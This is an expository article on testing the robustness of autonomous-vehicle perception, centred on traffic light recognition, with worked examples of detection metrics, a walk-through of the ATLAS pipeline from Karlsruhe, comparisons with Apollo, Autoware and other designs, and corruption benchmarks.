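# Testing the robustness of perception in autonomous vehicles, from single components to the full pipeline

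## Perception, robustness and the levels at which both are tested

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can carry out some or all of the driving task itself. To do this, it needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings, including where the lanes run, which objects are cars and which are pedestrians, how fast they are moving, and what the signs and signals mean. The perception system supplies this description, using sensors and software to detect, classify and track what is on and around the road. Its robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions differ from those its developers built or trained it for, such as when a system trained mostly on dry daylight footage has to work in low sun on a wet road.

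Traffic light recognition, a small example of the problem, involves finding the lights in view, reading their state and deciding which apply to the vehicle. In *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) group traffic lights with signs, stop lines and other elements that carry traffic rules. They note that cameras dominate for this group because the elements are small, finely detailed and dependent on colour. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, mostly play a supporting role. A vehicle may therefore use all three kinds of sensor to detect a pedestrian but in effect rely on cameras alone to read the colour of a traffic light.

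### One camera frame through the pipeline

The pipeline runs from the sensors through perception, prediction and planning to braking and steering. Suppose a car approaches a junction and its front camera records an image. A detector, usually a deep neural network, turns the image into a list of detected objects. Each entry contains a rectangular box around the object, a class label and a confidence score, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge". If the car also has lidar or radar, a fusion step combines their data with the camera's, either before detection or afterwards, by matching the boxes.

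A tracker then links the entries across frames, so that the van in this image and the van in the last one become a single object with a path and a speed. Prediction extends the paths of other road users into the near future. Planning computes a trajectory that avoids them and obeys the traffic rules; if there is a red light ahead, the trajectory should end at the stop line. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car slows, the camera takes its next image from a new position, and the chain runs again. The simulations in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran this chain 20 times a second. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 0.7 metres between frames at that rate.

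Errors can change as they pass through the pipeline. In another *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how a false reading affects later stages. Tracking can filter out an intermittent error or turn it into a steady one. Prediction can turn a small position error into an apparent collision course.

End-to-end driving models merge these steps to varying degrees. Such a model is a neural network, usually trained to imitate expert drivers, that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or to control commands. Sahu and colleagues tested two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser. Transfuser compresses camera and lidar data into a list of 512 numbers, predicts the car's next waypoints from that list and leaves the steering and braking to a separate controller. Interfuser also outputs a map of nearby objects and information about the traffic rules,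 which a safety controller then uses. Testers can score the detections from a modular pipeline, but they can't score Transfuser's 512 numbers in the same way because nobody can say what the correct values would be.

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, of whom 80 worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones. None of the 20 reported tests that use full access to the system's internals.

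### Where the vehicle may drive itself, and who is watching

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself, so it determines what robustness has to cover. If the domain includes rainy nights in a city, the reflection of a red lamp in a wet road is an ordinary condition that the system must handle. If the domain excludes snow, the vehicle needs a reliable way to detect snow and hand over control or stop.

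The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels of automation, which Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) summarise in an earlier *SoK*. At Level 0 the vehicle may warn the driver but does not drive. At Level 1 the system controls either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At both levels the driver must monitor the system and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 driver may look away while the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, but must take over when the system requests it. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited domain, and Level 5 needs no driver anywhere.

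A human therefore has to catch errors up to Level 2 and remains the fallback at Level 3. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the Waymo Driver, which operates robotaxis, at Level 4 and Tesla's Full Self-Driving at Level 2. If a Level 2 system misreads a red light as green, an attentive driver can brake. At Level 4, according to Shen and colleagues, a remote operator usually takes over only after the vehicle has reached a fail-safe state. The same misreading would not by itself trigger that state.

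### Three threats to robustness

Natural variation comes from ordinary road and weather conditions, such as rain, fog, glare, darkness, an unfamiliar lamp housing or a branch across the signal. Sensor faults, such as a dirty lens, dead pixels or a misaligned camera, arise in the vehicle itself. Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to the scene or the sensor data, made to cause an error, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a laser aimed at the camera. Corruption is any non-deliberate degradation of sensor data. It includes glare and a dirty lens but not an unfamiliar lamp housing, which the camera may record clearly.

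The image alone may not show which threat produced it. One attack that Sahu and colleagues studied uses sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. They simulated it by blurring the camera images, and a tester would imitate vibration or poor focus in much the same way. Weather and faults occur with some frequency, so a tester can learn something about the risk they pose by averaging results over many sampled conditions. But an attacker can pick the moment and the pattern that do the most harm, so a good average is little evidence that the system would withstand an attack.

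Shen and colleagues distinguish two aims of attacks on traffic light recognition. One is to make a red light register as green, which may send the vehicle through the junction. The other is to produce a permanent red, which can strand the vehicle and block the traffic behind it.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies on the difference between simulation and reality, distinguishes robustness from realism, since stable performance under disturbance does not establish that a test corresponds to the real world. For example, a system could pass many tests in simulated rain that does not resemble real rain.

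### Precision, recall, overlap and mAP

To score a detector, a tester must decide when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a traffic light is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 5 pixels too far to the right. Each box covers 20 × 50 = 1,000 pixels. They share 15 × 50 = 750 pixels and together cover 1,000 + 1,000 − 750 = 1,250, so the IoU is 750 / 1,250 = 0.6. The predicted box counts as correct if the test requires an IoU of 0.5, but if the test requires 0.7, the box counts as a false detection and the light also counts as missed.

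Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. Suppose a small test set contains four red lights and the detector outputs four "red light" boxes, sorted here by confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
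| 0.60 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.40 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision summarizes this table in one number. In its simplest form, the tester adds up the precision at each correct detection, counts zero for each light the detector missed, and divides by the number of real lights: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the values, and some average over several IoU thresholds. If the same detector finds every green light without a false alarm, its average precision for green is 1.00. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the classes, here about 0.84.

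The mAP of 0.84 leaves out things that matter at a junction, even if it looks decent. Average precision combines results across all confidence thresholds, while a vehicle typically runs with a fixed one. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector finds only two of the four red lights and reports one that does not exist. The mean also gives every class the same weight, so the mAP would still be 0.84 if the results for red and green were swapped, although missing a red light is normally more dangerous than missing a green one.

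Measuring robustness requires two mAP scores, one on clean images and one on degraded images. The tester reports the drop from the first to the second.

### Two separate distinctions between tests

A component-level test scores one part of the pipeline, such as an object detector, on its own output, while a system-level test scores what the vehicle does, such as whether it stops at the line. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines a system-level failure as behaviour of the autonomous system that deviates from its functional or safety requirements. By this definition, a wrong label on a traffic light is a system-level failure only if it leads to such behaviour.

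Whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop depends on where the input comes from. An open-loop test runs on recorded data, so the system's output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. Since one distinction concerns what the tester scores and the other concerns the input, they can combine in four ways:

| | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
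|---|---|---|
| **Component-level** | Run the detector on recorded junction images and compute mAP | Let the full pipeline drive in a simulator and score the detector on the frames that result |
| **System-level** | Feed a recorded drive to the full pipeline and compare its planned path with the human driver's | Let the full pipeline drive towards a red light and check whether the car stops at the line |

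Sahu and colleagues distinguish the two open-loop cases by whether the tester compares a single model's predictions with the correct labels or the whole system's trajectory with an expert's. They consider open-loop tests insufficient. For example, suppose a human driver in a recorded drive brakes for a red light, but the system under test misses the light and plans to continue at 50 km/h. Every later frame still comes from the slowing car, so the system gets more chances to detect the light from positions that its own driving would never have put it in. An open-loop test can register the bad plan, but it cannot show where the car would have ended up.

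Many publications do not separate the distinction between component and full-pipeline testing from that between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Shen and colleagues, for example, describe component-level evaluation as excluding both the rest of the pipeline and closed-loop control, and system-level evaluation as including both. A test of the full pipeline on recorded data fits neither description, which affects how their figures should be interpreted.

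### How research has divided between the levels

Those figures come from a review of 53 papers on attacks against the AI components of driving systems and defences against them. Shen and colleagues searched the leading conferences from 2017 to 2021 and sorted the work into 63 entries, since one paper can target several components. Of these entries, 90.5% included a component-level test and 25.4% (16 of 63) included some form of system-level test. Some did both, but 74.6% tested only the component. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the system-level share was only 7.4%. In research on the security of drones and of speech recognition, 100% and 94% of attack papers included a system-level test.

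Just two of the entries concerned traffic light detection, both from 2021, and one of those included a system-level test, in simulation.

Expense and effort explain much of the imbalance. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable test vehicle at about $250,000, excluding the test site and engineering work, and adapting a simulator for attack experiments also takes considerable effort. They built a shared simulation platform in response. The imbalance is probably larger than it appears in their selection of papers, because they excluded papers that altered digital images without showing that anyone could do the same on a road, and such papers would seldom have involved a moving vehicle.

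These numbers describe the security literature up to about 2021. There seems to be no newer count of the same thing, and later reviews measure related but different quantities. Khan and colleagues examined 48 attack studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that most used datasets or simulation, with only a subset tested physically. A physical test can still evaluate only the detector, so this finding does not show how many studies tested at the system level. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues read 50 papers in full and kept 21 for their taxonomy of system-level attacks. They excluded some because the experiments never ran a driving system or reported no vehicle behaviour, but others for unrelated reasons, so 21 out of 50 is not an estimate of how common system-level testing is.

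Outside security research, testing seems more evenly split between perception and full driving systems. Among the 235 simulation studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 37 tested a full driving system and 40 tested camera perception, though 89 tested no driving function. Of the 235, 107 used perception measures and 34 used safety outcomes, such as collisions. Only 61 combined at least two of four families of measures (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety), and a study that reports both a detection score and a collision rate may not have examined whether one affects the other.

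Liao and colleagues surveyed people about their testing instead of counting publications. Of the 80 respondents who worked on modular systems, 39 tested modules and 21 tested both modules and the whole system, which leaves 20 who tested only the whole system. About half therefore did some system-level testing, twice the share in the 2022 review. The sample may not be representative, though, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and 5,200 emails, and 59% of the respondents came from research institutes. The answers also don't show how thorough the tests were.

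## How a traffic light recognition pipeline reaches a decision

Even when a detector draws a box around a lamp and labels it "red", the car may not need to stop, because the lamp may control another lane or the label may be wrong in that frame. *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers every step from camera image to driving decision. The research group, from the FZI Research Center for Information Technology and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Karlsruhe, Germany, ran the system on public roads in CoCar NextGen, a research vehicle based on an Audi Q5. ATLAS is the name of the image dataset that the group released with the system, and the system itself has no name.

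### Three cameras and a detector

CoCar NextGen uses three front cameras because no single lens covers the whole approach to a junction. A light's state usually becomes recognisable once the light is two to four pixels wide in the image. This happens about 200 metres away with the telephoto camera, 130 metres with the medium one and 50 metres with the wide-angle one. European traffic lights often stand near the stop line, so they can be almost overhead when the car is close to the junction, and a narrow lens can't capture them there. If the medium camera points level, for example, a lamp 4 metres above it leaves the top of the image when the car is about 11 metres away.

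Two copies of the same detector run at once. One always processes the medium camera's images. The other uses the telephoto camera until the car is within 10 metres of the junction, then switches to the wide-angle one.

The detector belongs to the YOLO family of fast neural networks, which find and classify objects in a single pass over the image. Each of the 25 classes in the ATLAS dataset combines a colour with a pictogram, the arrow or plain circle on the lens. The best version, YOLO11x, reached an mAP50 of 0.72 on the test images, where "50" means that a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, its mAP was 0.54. For small lights, an offset of a few pixels lowers the IoU sharply. If the true box is 4 pixels wide and the detector's box is the same size but 2 pixels to the side, the IoU is 2/6 ≈ 0.33 and the detection counts as false, even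 if the colour is right.

Detection fails when the lamp is too small, too dim or too washed out by sunlight, when a branch or a lorry hides it, or when something else resembles a traffic light. Arrows are harder to recognise than colours. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on DriveU, a public dataset from German cities, and tested it on ten drives around Karlsruhe. It almost always identified colours correctly, but it misread arrows at long range and reported lights where there were none. It could not recognise combined straight-and-right arrows at all, because DriveU contains no examples. Its mAP was 0.28 on 600 newly labelled images from Karlsruhe, compared with 0.61 on DriveU's own test images. Further training on local images raised it to 0.959. The ATLAS dataset adds the missing arrow and images of heavy rain.

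### Matching detections to mapped lights

A detection gives a position in an image, which the car must match to a physical light. ATLAS uses a high-definition map for this. The map stores each light's 3D position, its pictogram and its signal group. A signal group is a set of lights that control the same movement and always show the same state.

To compare detections with the map, the system turns the centre of each box into a ray that runs from the camera into the world. For a box centred on pixel (x, y), the direction of the ray relative to the camera is

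((x − cₓ) / fₓ, (y − c_y) / f_y, 1)

where (cₓ, c_y) is the optical centre of the image and fₓ and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels. The system scales this vector to unit length and rotates it into the map's coordinates. A single image doesn't reveal how far away the lamp is, so it could lie anywhere along the ray. The system therefore computes the shortest distance from every ray to every mapped light in a region that extends 180 metres ahead.

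With perfect data, every ray would pass through a mapped light, but the camera calibration, the car's estimated position and heading, the boxes and the map all have small errors. A heading error of one degree moves a ray 1.7 metres sideways at a distance of 100 metres, which can be enough to confuse one signal with its neighbour.

ATLAS pairs rays and lights one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the assignment with the lowest total cost. The cost is the distance in metres, capped at 10, and the system accepts a pair only if the distance is below 2 metres. Suppose two mapped lights hang 3 metres apart, the left one for traffic going straight on and the right one for right turns, and a localisation error shifts both rays 1.8 metres to the left:

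| | Distance to left mapped light | Distance to right mapped light |
|---|---|---|
| **Ray from the left lamp** | 1.8 m | 4.8 m |
| **Ray from the right lamp** | 1.2 m | 1.8 m |

If each mapped light took the nearest ray, the light for straight-on traffic would get the colour of the right-turn lamp. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by minimising the total distance, which is 3.6 metres for the correct pairing and 6.0 metres for the swapped one. But this only works if the detector finds both lamps. If a branch hides the left one, the remaining ray is closest to the wrong light, and the system accepts the match because they are 1.2 metres apart.

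The map can also be out of date. A temporary signal at roadworks has no mapped position, so detections of it match nothing and don't affect the car. A light that the city has removed may stay in the map, where no detection will match it.

### A buffer of nine detections

Each mapped light has its own buffer, a temporal filter that holds the last nine detections matched to that light from either camera stream. Each detection's weight starts at the detector's confidence score and falls linearly to zero over three seconds. The weight halves if the pictogram disagrees with the map, which gives some protection against the mismatch in the example above. The system adds up the weights for each state and chooses the state with the highest total, so one misread frame seldom changes the result.

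If each stream delivers 20 detections a second, nine detections span less than a quarter of a second, so the three-second decay hardly matters until the detections stop. If a lorry hides a green light, the buffer can keep green detections for up to three seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres, and the light may have turned red. Polley and colleagues don't report such a case, but their settings appear to allow it.

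Flashing signals are a problem for this kind of filter. If a lamp flashes yellow once a second, each yellow or dark phase lasts long enough to fill the buffer, so the filter's output may alternate too.

All the lights in a signal group must show the same state, so the pipeline assigns the whole group the state it recognized with the highest confidence on any one light. If something hides one light, the pipeline can use another, but a turning lane with a single light has no such backup. Even with several lights, one confident misreading can override correct but less confident readings of the others.

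### From the signal group to the stop line

The driving software uses the map and the planned trajectory to determine which signal group applies to the car. A map error can therefore make the car obey the wrong light even if it recognises every colour correctly. This may happen if the road authority has changed which lanes may turn and the map is out of date.

Researchers have tried to identify the relevant light without the map. One simple rule is to choose the largest and highest light in the image, but according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), such assumptions often fail at complex junctions. Polley and colleagues (2024) inferred relevance from the arrows painted on the road. Their classifier for picking out the relevant arrows was 96% accurate on DriveU images, but its predictions were not good enough when they ran it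 in the car.

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, trained a network to determine directly from one front-camera image whether the signals permit going straight, turning left, turning right or making a U-turn. Its go-or-stop output was correct in 93.6% of cases on 5,147 validation images, but when the correct output was "stop", it gave "go" 13.7% of the time. The published rates imply that only about a quarter of the correct outputs were "stop", partly because right turns often have no signal of their own and count as "go", so this more dangerous error lowers the overall accuracy only slightly. The network had no map or earlier frames to correct it, so 13.7% is not an estimate of how often a complete pipeline would make this mistake.

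If the state of the relevant group is unknown, ATLAS treats it as red. This is cautious, but it can make the car stop for a light that exists only in the map, at a junction where the driver behind sees no reason to stop. The rule also does not help with temporary signals at roadworks, because the map lists no group there for ATLAS to treat as red.

At a yellow light, the planner calculates whether the car can stop safely before the line, and drives through if it can't. *Traffic Light*, a documentation page for the open-source driving system Autoware, describes a rule that also considers how long the yellow lasts. At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 metres during a three-second yellow. If its planner brakes at no more than 2 m/s², it needs 48 metres to stop. Between 42 and 48 metres from the line, it can neither cross before red nor stop gently. In this "dilemma zone", Autoware relaxes its braking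 limit and makes an emergency stop. With the same limit, the ATLAS rule would send the car through, and it would cross the line just after the light turned red.

### What the road results measure

Polley and colleagues drove CoCar NextGen autonomously in Karlsruhe for 230 minutes, and the safety driver never had to override the system's decisions by braking or accelerating. They labelled the first ten minutes of camera recordings by hand, starting 120 metres before each junction or wherever the relevant light first came into view. Within that range, the pipeline reported the correct state for the relevant signal group 99.33% of the time. Delays after colour changes account for the remaining 0.67%.

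The system briefly reported a wrong state twice in the ten minutes, once when a tree branch partly hid the light and once when a post did. Both errors occurred beyond 120 metres and involved turns with only one light. When a light was visible from far away, the system first detected and matched it at 169.5 metres on average. That leaves some margin, since a car braking gently (1 m/s²) from 50 km/h needs 96 metres to stop.

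The reaction time consists of processing time and a delay from the buffer. Preparing and transferring an image takes 34 milliseconds on average, detection takes 46, and matching and filtering take less than 1, for a total of about 81. When a light changes, the buffer needs three to five new detections to outvote the old ones, which adds 103 milliseconds. The average reaction time is therefore 184 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres. The worst case was 381 milliseconds, or 5.3 metres, for a group with a single light that was hard to see and that only the wide-angle camera captured. Both misreadings also occurred where the pipeline had no second light to use.

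The detector's mAP50 of 0.72 cannot be compared directly with the pipeline's state accuracy, because the two scores count different things on different images. They therefore don't show that the detector fails 28% of the time and that the rest of the pipeline repairs almost all of these failures. The mAP covers every vehicle light in view, including distant ones and those for other lanes. It gives a rare arrow class as much weight as an ordinary red circle, and it counts a correct colour with the wrong arrow as an error. The state accuracy test covered only the relevant group of lights, for which the map already supplies the arrow, and the pipeline could combine several frames, cameras and lights. The images also differ in difficulty, because the research group deliberately added images to the dataset on which its earlier models had made mistakes, whereas the ten-minute recording contains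 whatever the car happened to pass.

State accuracy can also be misleading because it is a share of time. A car that waits at a red light for a minute collects a minute of correct and nearly identical readings. Colour changes are harder to recognise, and there were few of them. Even if the car was within range of a light for the full ten minutes, a 0.67% share is only 4 seconds of delay. At 184 milliseconds per change, that is about 22 changes at most.

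Such a small sample can't rule out fairly frequent errors. If the pipeline misread a nearby light once every 3.3 minutes on average, a ten-minute sample would still have a 5% chance of containing no misreading. The 230 minutes are stronger evidence, but by the same calculation they are compatible with a necessary override every 77 minutes. They are also a less specific measure of recognition errors, since a safety driver doesn't need to intervene when the pipeline briefly misreads a light that is still far away. The drive provides little evidence about robustness, because it took place in one city with the same car and cameras that had recorded the ATLAS images.

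### Other designs

An older approach uses a map of traffic lights to search only the parts of the image where a light should appear. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, presented methods for building the map automatically and using it to predict where the lights will be. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* documents a later version in Apollo 2.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. One network finds the light's exact bounding box within an enlarged search region, a second classifies the colour, and a final step checks the result against recent ones. For example, since yellow should follow green, Apollo treats any yellow after red as red until it detects green.

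Searching a small region saves computing time and avoids false detections elsewhere in the image. But if a localisation error puts the real light outside the region, even a perfect detector can't find it. ATLAS searches the whole image, so the same error affects only the matching.

Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, also searched the whole image, then used the map to discard irrelevant detections. Their system determined the traffic light state from each frame separately, without a temporal filter. On recorded drives in Vitória, Brazil, the output flickered at long range, and in one recording the system classified 12 of 1,025 frames with a red light as green. These problems could come from the missing filter, but also from the detector, which was older than the one in ATLAS and worked on smaller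 images.

A hidden Markov model is a more elaborate filter than the ATLAS buffer. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) used one in the University of Toronto's entry to a student competition. The model treats the true state of the light as hidden and keeps a probability for each possible state. At every frame, it updates these probabilities using the probability of each change, such as green to yellow, then multiplies them by how well each state fits the detector's output. A change that the signal sequence forbids therefore needs much more evidence than a normal one. This may delay a correct reading if the yellow phase passed while the light was blocked from view.

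On about 10,000 test images, the detector alone classified 92.8% of lights correctly, and adding the map did not change that figure. Tracking and filtering raised it to 96.0%. The test included fully hidden lights, which Wu and colleagues could label because they controlled some of the signals. Their system checks separately for flashing, using the proportion of recent frames in which the lamp was lit. This check needs time to respond, and in 195 test cases the system reported a flashing arrow as off. Unlike ATLAS, aUToLights can handle a light missing from the map. It estimates the distance from the size of the bounding box and the standard dimensions of a traffic light, then tracks the light.

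Autoware separates detection from classification. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default setup uses a map to project the lights on the route into the camera image, refines each region with a detector, and then classifies vehicle and pedestrian signals with separate classifiers. It also uses lidar to mark lights that an object hides from the camera. Autoware's developers debated the separation in an online discussion, *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture*. Its supporters argued that engineers can inspect each stage and find faults more easily, while a single network would be simpler and avoid delays between stages. Participants also pointed out that the classes red, yellow, green and unknown are not enough in Japan, where a signal can show red together with green arrows for some directions.

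Autoware chooses a group's colour by converting each light's confidence p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and summing these for each colour, rather than by following the most confident light. Suppose one light reads green with confidence 0.95 and two read red with 0.94. Green scores 2.9 and red 5.5, so the group is red. If the same values came out of the ATLAS buffers, the group would be green.

The designs also differ in what happens when there is no usable reading:

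| System | Where it looks for lights | No usable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Polley and colleagues (ATLAS) | Whole image, then matches to the map | Treats the group as red |
| Fairfield and Urmson | Region three times the projected size of the mapped light | Assumes yellow |
| Apollo 2.0 | Enlarged region around the mapped light | Keeps the last certain state if it was stable, otherwise reports "black" or "unknown" |
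| Possatti and colleagues | Whole image, then keeps boxes near a mapped light | Reports "off", and the car stops |
| Wu and colleagues (aUToLights) | Whole image, then matches to the map | Stops reporting the light after 15 frames |
| Autoware | Region around each mapped light on the route | Goes if it has never registered the signal, stops if it has lost it |

If the camera never detects a mapped light, ATLAS stops the car even when the light is green, while Autoware's documented rule lets the car continue even when the light is red.

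Some traffic lights broadcast their state by radio, which avoids the problems of small lamps, glare and occlusion. ATLAS can use these messages, but Polley and colleagues ignored them in the evaluation and describe such transmitters as sparsely deployed. A vehicle that uses both camera and radio needs a rule for when they disagree. By default, Autoware uses the result with the higher confidence. It also offers a stricter mode that accepts a colour only if both sources agree and otherwise reports "unknown". That mode protects against a misread red light, but it reports "unknown" at every junction without a transmitter.

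## Tests of single components on altered and difficult images

Driving around Karlsruhe may test a detector on thousands of traffic lights, but never in dense fog, in snow or through a cracked lens. To test these conditions, a tester can run the detector outside the car on images that contain them. The images can be real, or clean images altered with software. Either way, the tester needs correct answers to compare with the detector's output, and methods differ considerably in how they obtain them.

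### Real images sorted by condition

The most direct method is to sort labelled images by weather or time of day, or to test on a different dataset from the one used for training, and compare the scores. Suitable images of traffic lights are scarce. Polley and colleagues found no rain in two widely used public datasets, DriveU and the Californian LISA, and only a few images of very light rain in a third, from Bosch. Their own detector performed much worse in rain, so they included 2,776 images of medium to heavy rain among the 33,044 in ATLAS.

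YOLO11x scored an mAP50 of 0.53 on the ATLAS test images when trained on DriveU alone, and 0.72 when the ATLAS training images were added. On DriveU's own test images, adding them raised its score only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66, and lowered the older YOLOv8x's score from 0.62 to 0.59.

The rise of 0.19 is weak evidence of robustness to rain, because Polley and colleagues give no separate score for rain. Much of the rise may come from classes that DriveU lacks rather than from greater robustness. The 25 classes correspond to six pictograms in four states, plus "off". DriveU has no straight-and-right arrow, so a detector trained only on DriveU should score zero on the four classes with that arrow. If the retrained detector handles them as well as the average class, they account for 4/25 × 0.72 ≈ 0.12 of the rise. The new training images also came from the same cameras as the test images,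 which may have raised the score further.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, kept bad weather out of the training data altogether. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. The mAP50 of YOLO11m, a mid-sized version of YOLO11, fell by 24% in rain, 24% in snow and 54% at night. The night result varies widely between classes:

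| Class | Objects in the night images | Average precision, clear day | Average precision, night | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 22% |
| Person | 829 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Bus | 57 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 78% |
| Truck | 22 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 91% |
| Mean of the classes | | 0.68 | 0.32 | 54% |

Buses and trucks make up under 3% of the objects but half of the weight in the mean. If each class were weighted by its number of objects at night, the drop would be about 26%. That figure would hide the near-total failure on trucks, but the 54% figure depends heavily on very few vehicles. The detector found 5 of the 22 trucks, which is compatible with a true recall of about 8% to 45%. ATLAS has the same problem, with only 20 of its 72,998 annotations in one category. With 25 classes, a detector could fail completely on one and lose at most 0.04 of its mAP.

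YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than on clear days (0.688 against 0.682). Fog itself is unlikely to improve the score, so the ACDC fog images are probably easier in some other way. The cameras and roads changed along with the weather, so the published drops combine all three effects. A clear-weather test set from the ACDC cameras and roads would separate the effect of weather from the other two.

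Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores still matched how often their boxes were correct. For example, about 90% of boxes with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes, was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night for YOLO11m. For Faster R-CNN, an older design, it was 0.20 and 0.26. Calibration matters for a pipeline like the one in ATLAS, which weights detections by confidence. But the measure covers only boxes that the detector reports, so a detector can be well calibrated at night and still miss most of the trucks.

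### Keeping the road constant, and the cost of labels

One way to isolate the effect of weather is to drive the same route repeatedly. For *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018) drove a route around the University of Sydney every week for six months. They tested a network that assigns a class, such as road or building, to every pixel. There were too many images to label by hand, so they used lidar to find the road. Their program starts directly in front of the car, where the ground must be drivable because the car then drove over it. It moves outwards along each ring of lidar points until the surface bends sharply, as at a kerb. It then projects the road area it has found into the camera image, as the correct answer to compare with the network's output.

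Shadows and glare hardly affect lidar, so labels from lidar stay reliable even when the camera images are poor. The network's results varied with the weather, the shadows and the camera settings. The method covers only the road surface, and lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light. The radio messages that some junctions broadcast could perhaps supply labels for traffic lights instead.

Hand labels also become less reliable in the difficult conditions being tested. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a system that missed 0.67% of signs by day but only 0.17% at night. Signs reflect headlights strongly, and cars drive more slowly at night, which gives the tracker more frames per sign. But people checking the images also find it harder to see distant signs in the dark, and a sign that nobody labelled can't count as missed.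 The paper therefore treats the night figure as a lower bound on the true miss rate.

When a distant arrow was too small to read, Polley and colleagues took its label from later frames or from Google Street View, so a detector may also lose points for failing to report something the image doesn't show. They also used their best detector at the time to propose boxes, which one person corrected and a second reviewed. This saves work, but reviewers may overlook a light that the detector missed, which would inflate the scores of similar detectors in later tests.

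### Corruptions at graded severity

Software can add blur, noise or snow to images that already have labels. The tester then knows that nothing else has changed and can repeat the test at several strengths. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, set the pattern with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. If P(c,s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption is

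mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c,s)

and the relative performance under corruption is

rPC = mPC / P_clean.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 out of 100 on clean images and an average of 12.2 on corrupted ones, about a third of its clean score. On PASCAL VOC, a set of simpler everyday photographs, it kept 60% of its clean score. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which suggests that corruption may also badly affect the detection of traffic lights, since they are often small in the image.

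The ratio of corrupted to clean score, rPC, can improve even when a detector loses as many points as before. On COCO, another set of everyday photographs, giving Faster R-CNN a larger network for extracting image features raised its clean score from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lost about 18 points, yet rPC rose from 50% to 57%. For a car in the rain, the absolute score matters more, and the detector with the higher ratio can have the lower score in bad conditions. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score and YOLO11m kept 75%, but YOLO11m had the higher average in bad conditions, 0.51 against 0.45.

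A mean over 75 combinations can also hide a complete failure. If a detector keeps its full score in 74 of them and finds nothing in the heaviest snow, its rPC is still 98.7%. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends plotting performance against severity for each condition. These curves would also help set the operational design domain, since they show roughly where performance starts to collapse.

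Recent benchmarks apply the idea to vehicles with several sensors:

- KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are corrupted versions of two driving datasets. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses them to test detectors under 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data.
- *MSC-Bench* (2025) has 16 types of corruption, from weather to sensor failure, and covers six methods for detecting objects in 3D and four for building maps.
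- *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses 13 types. Two affect only the camera, two only the lidar, and nine affect both.

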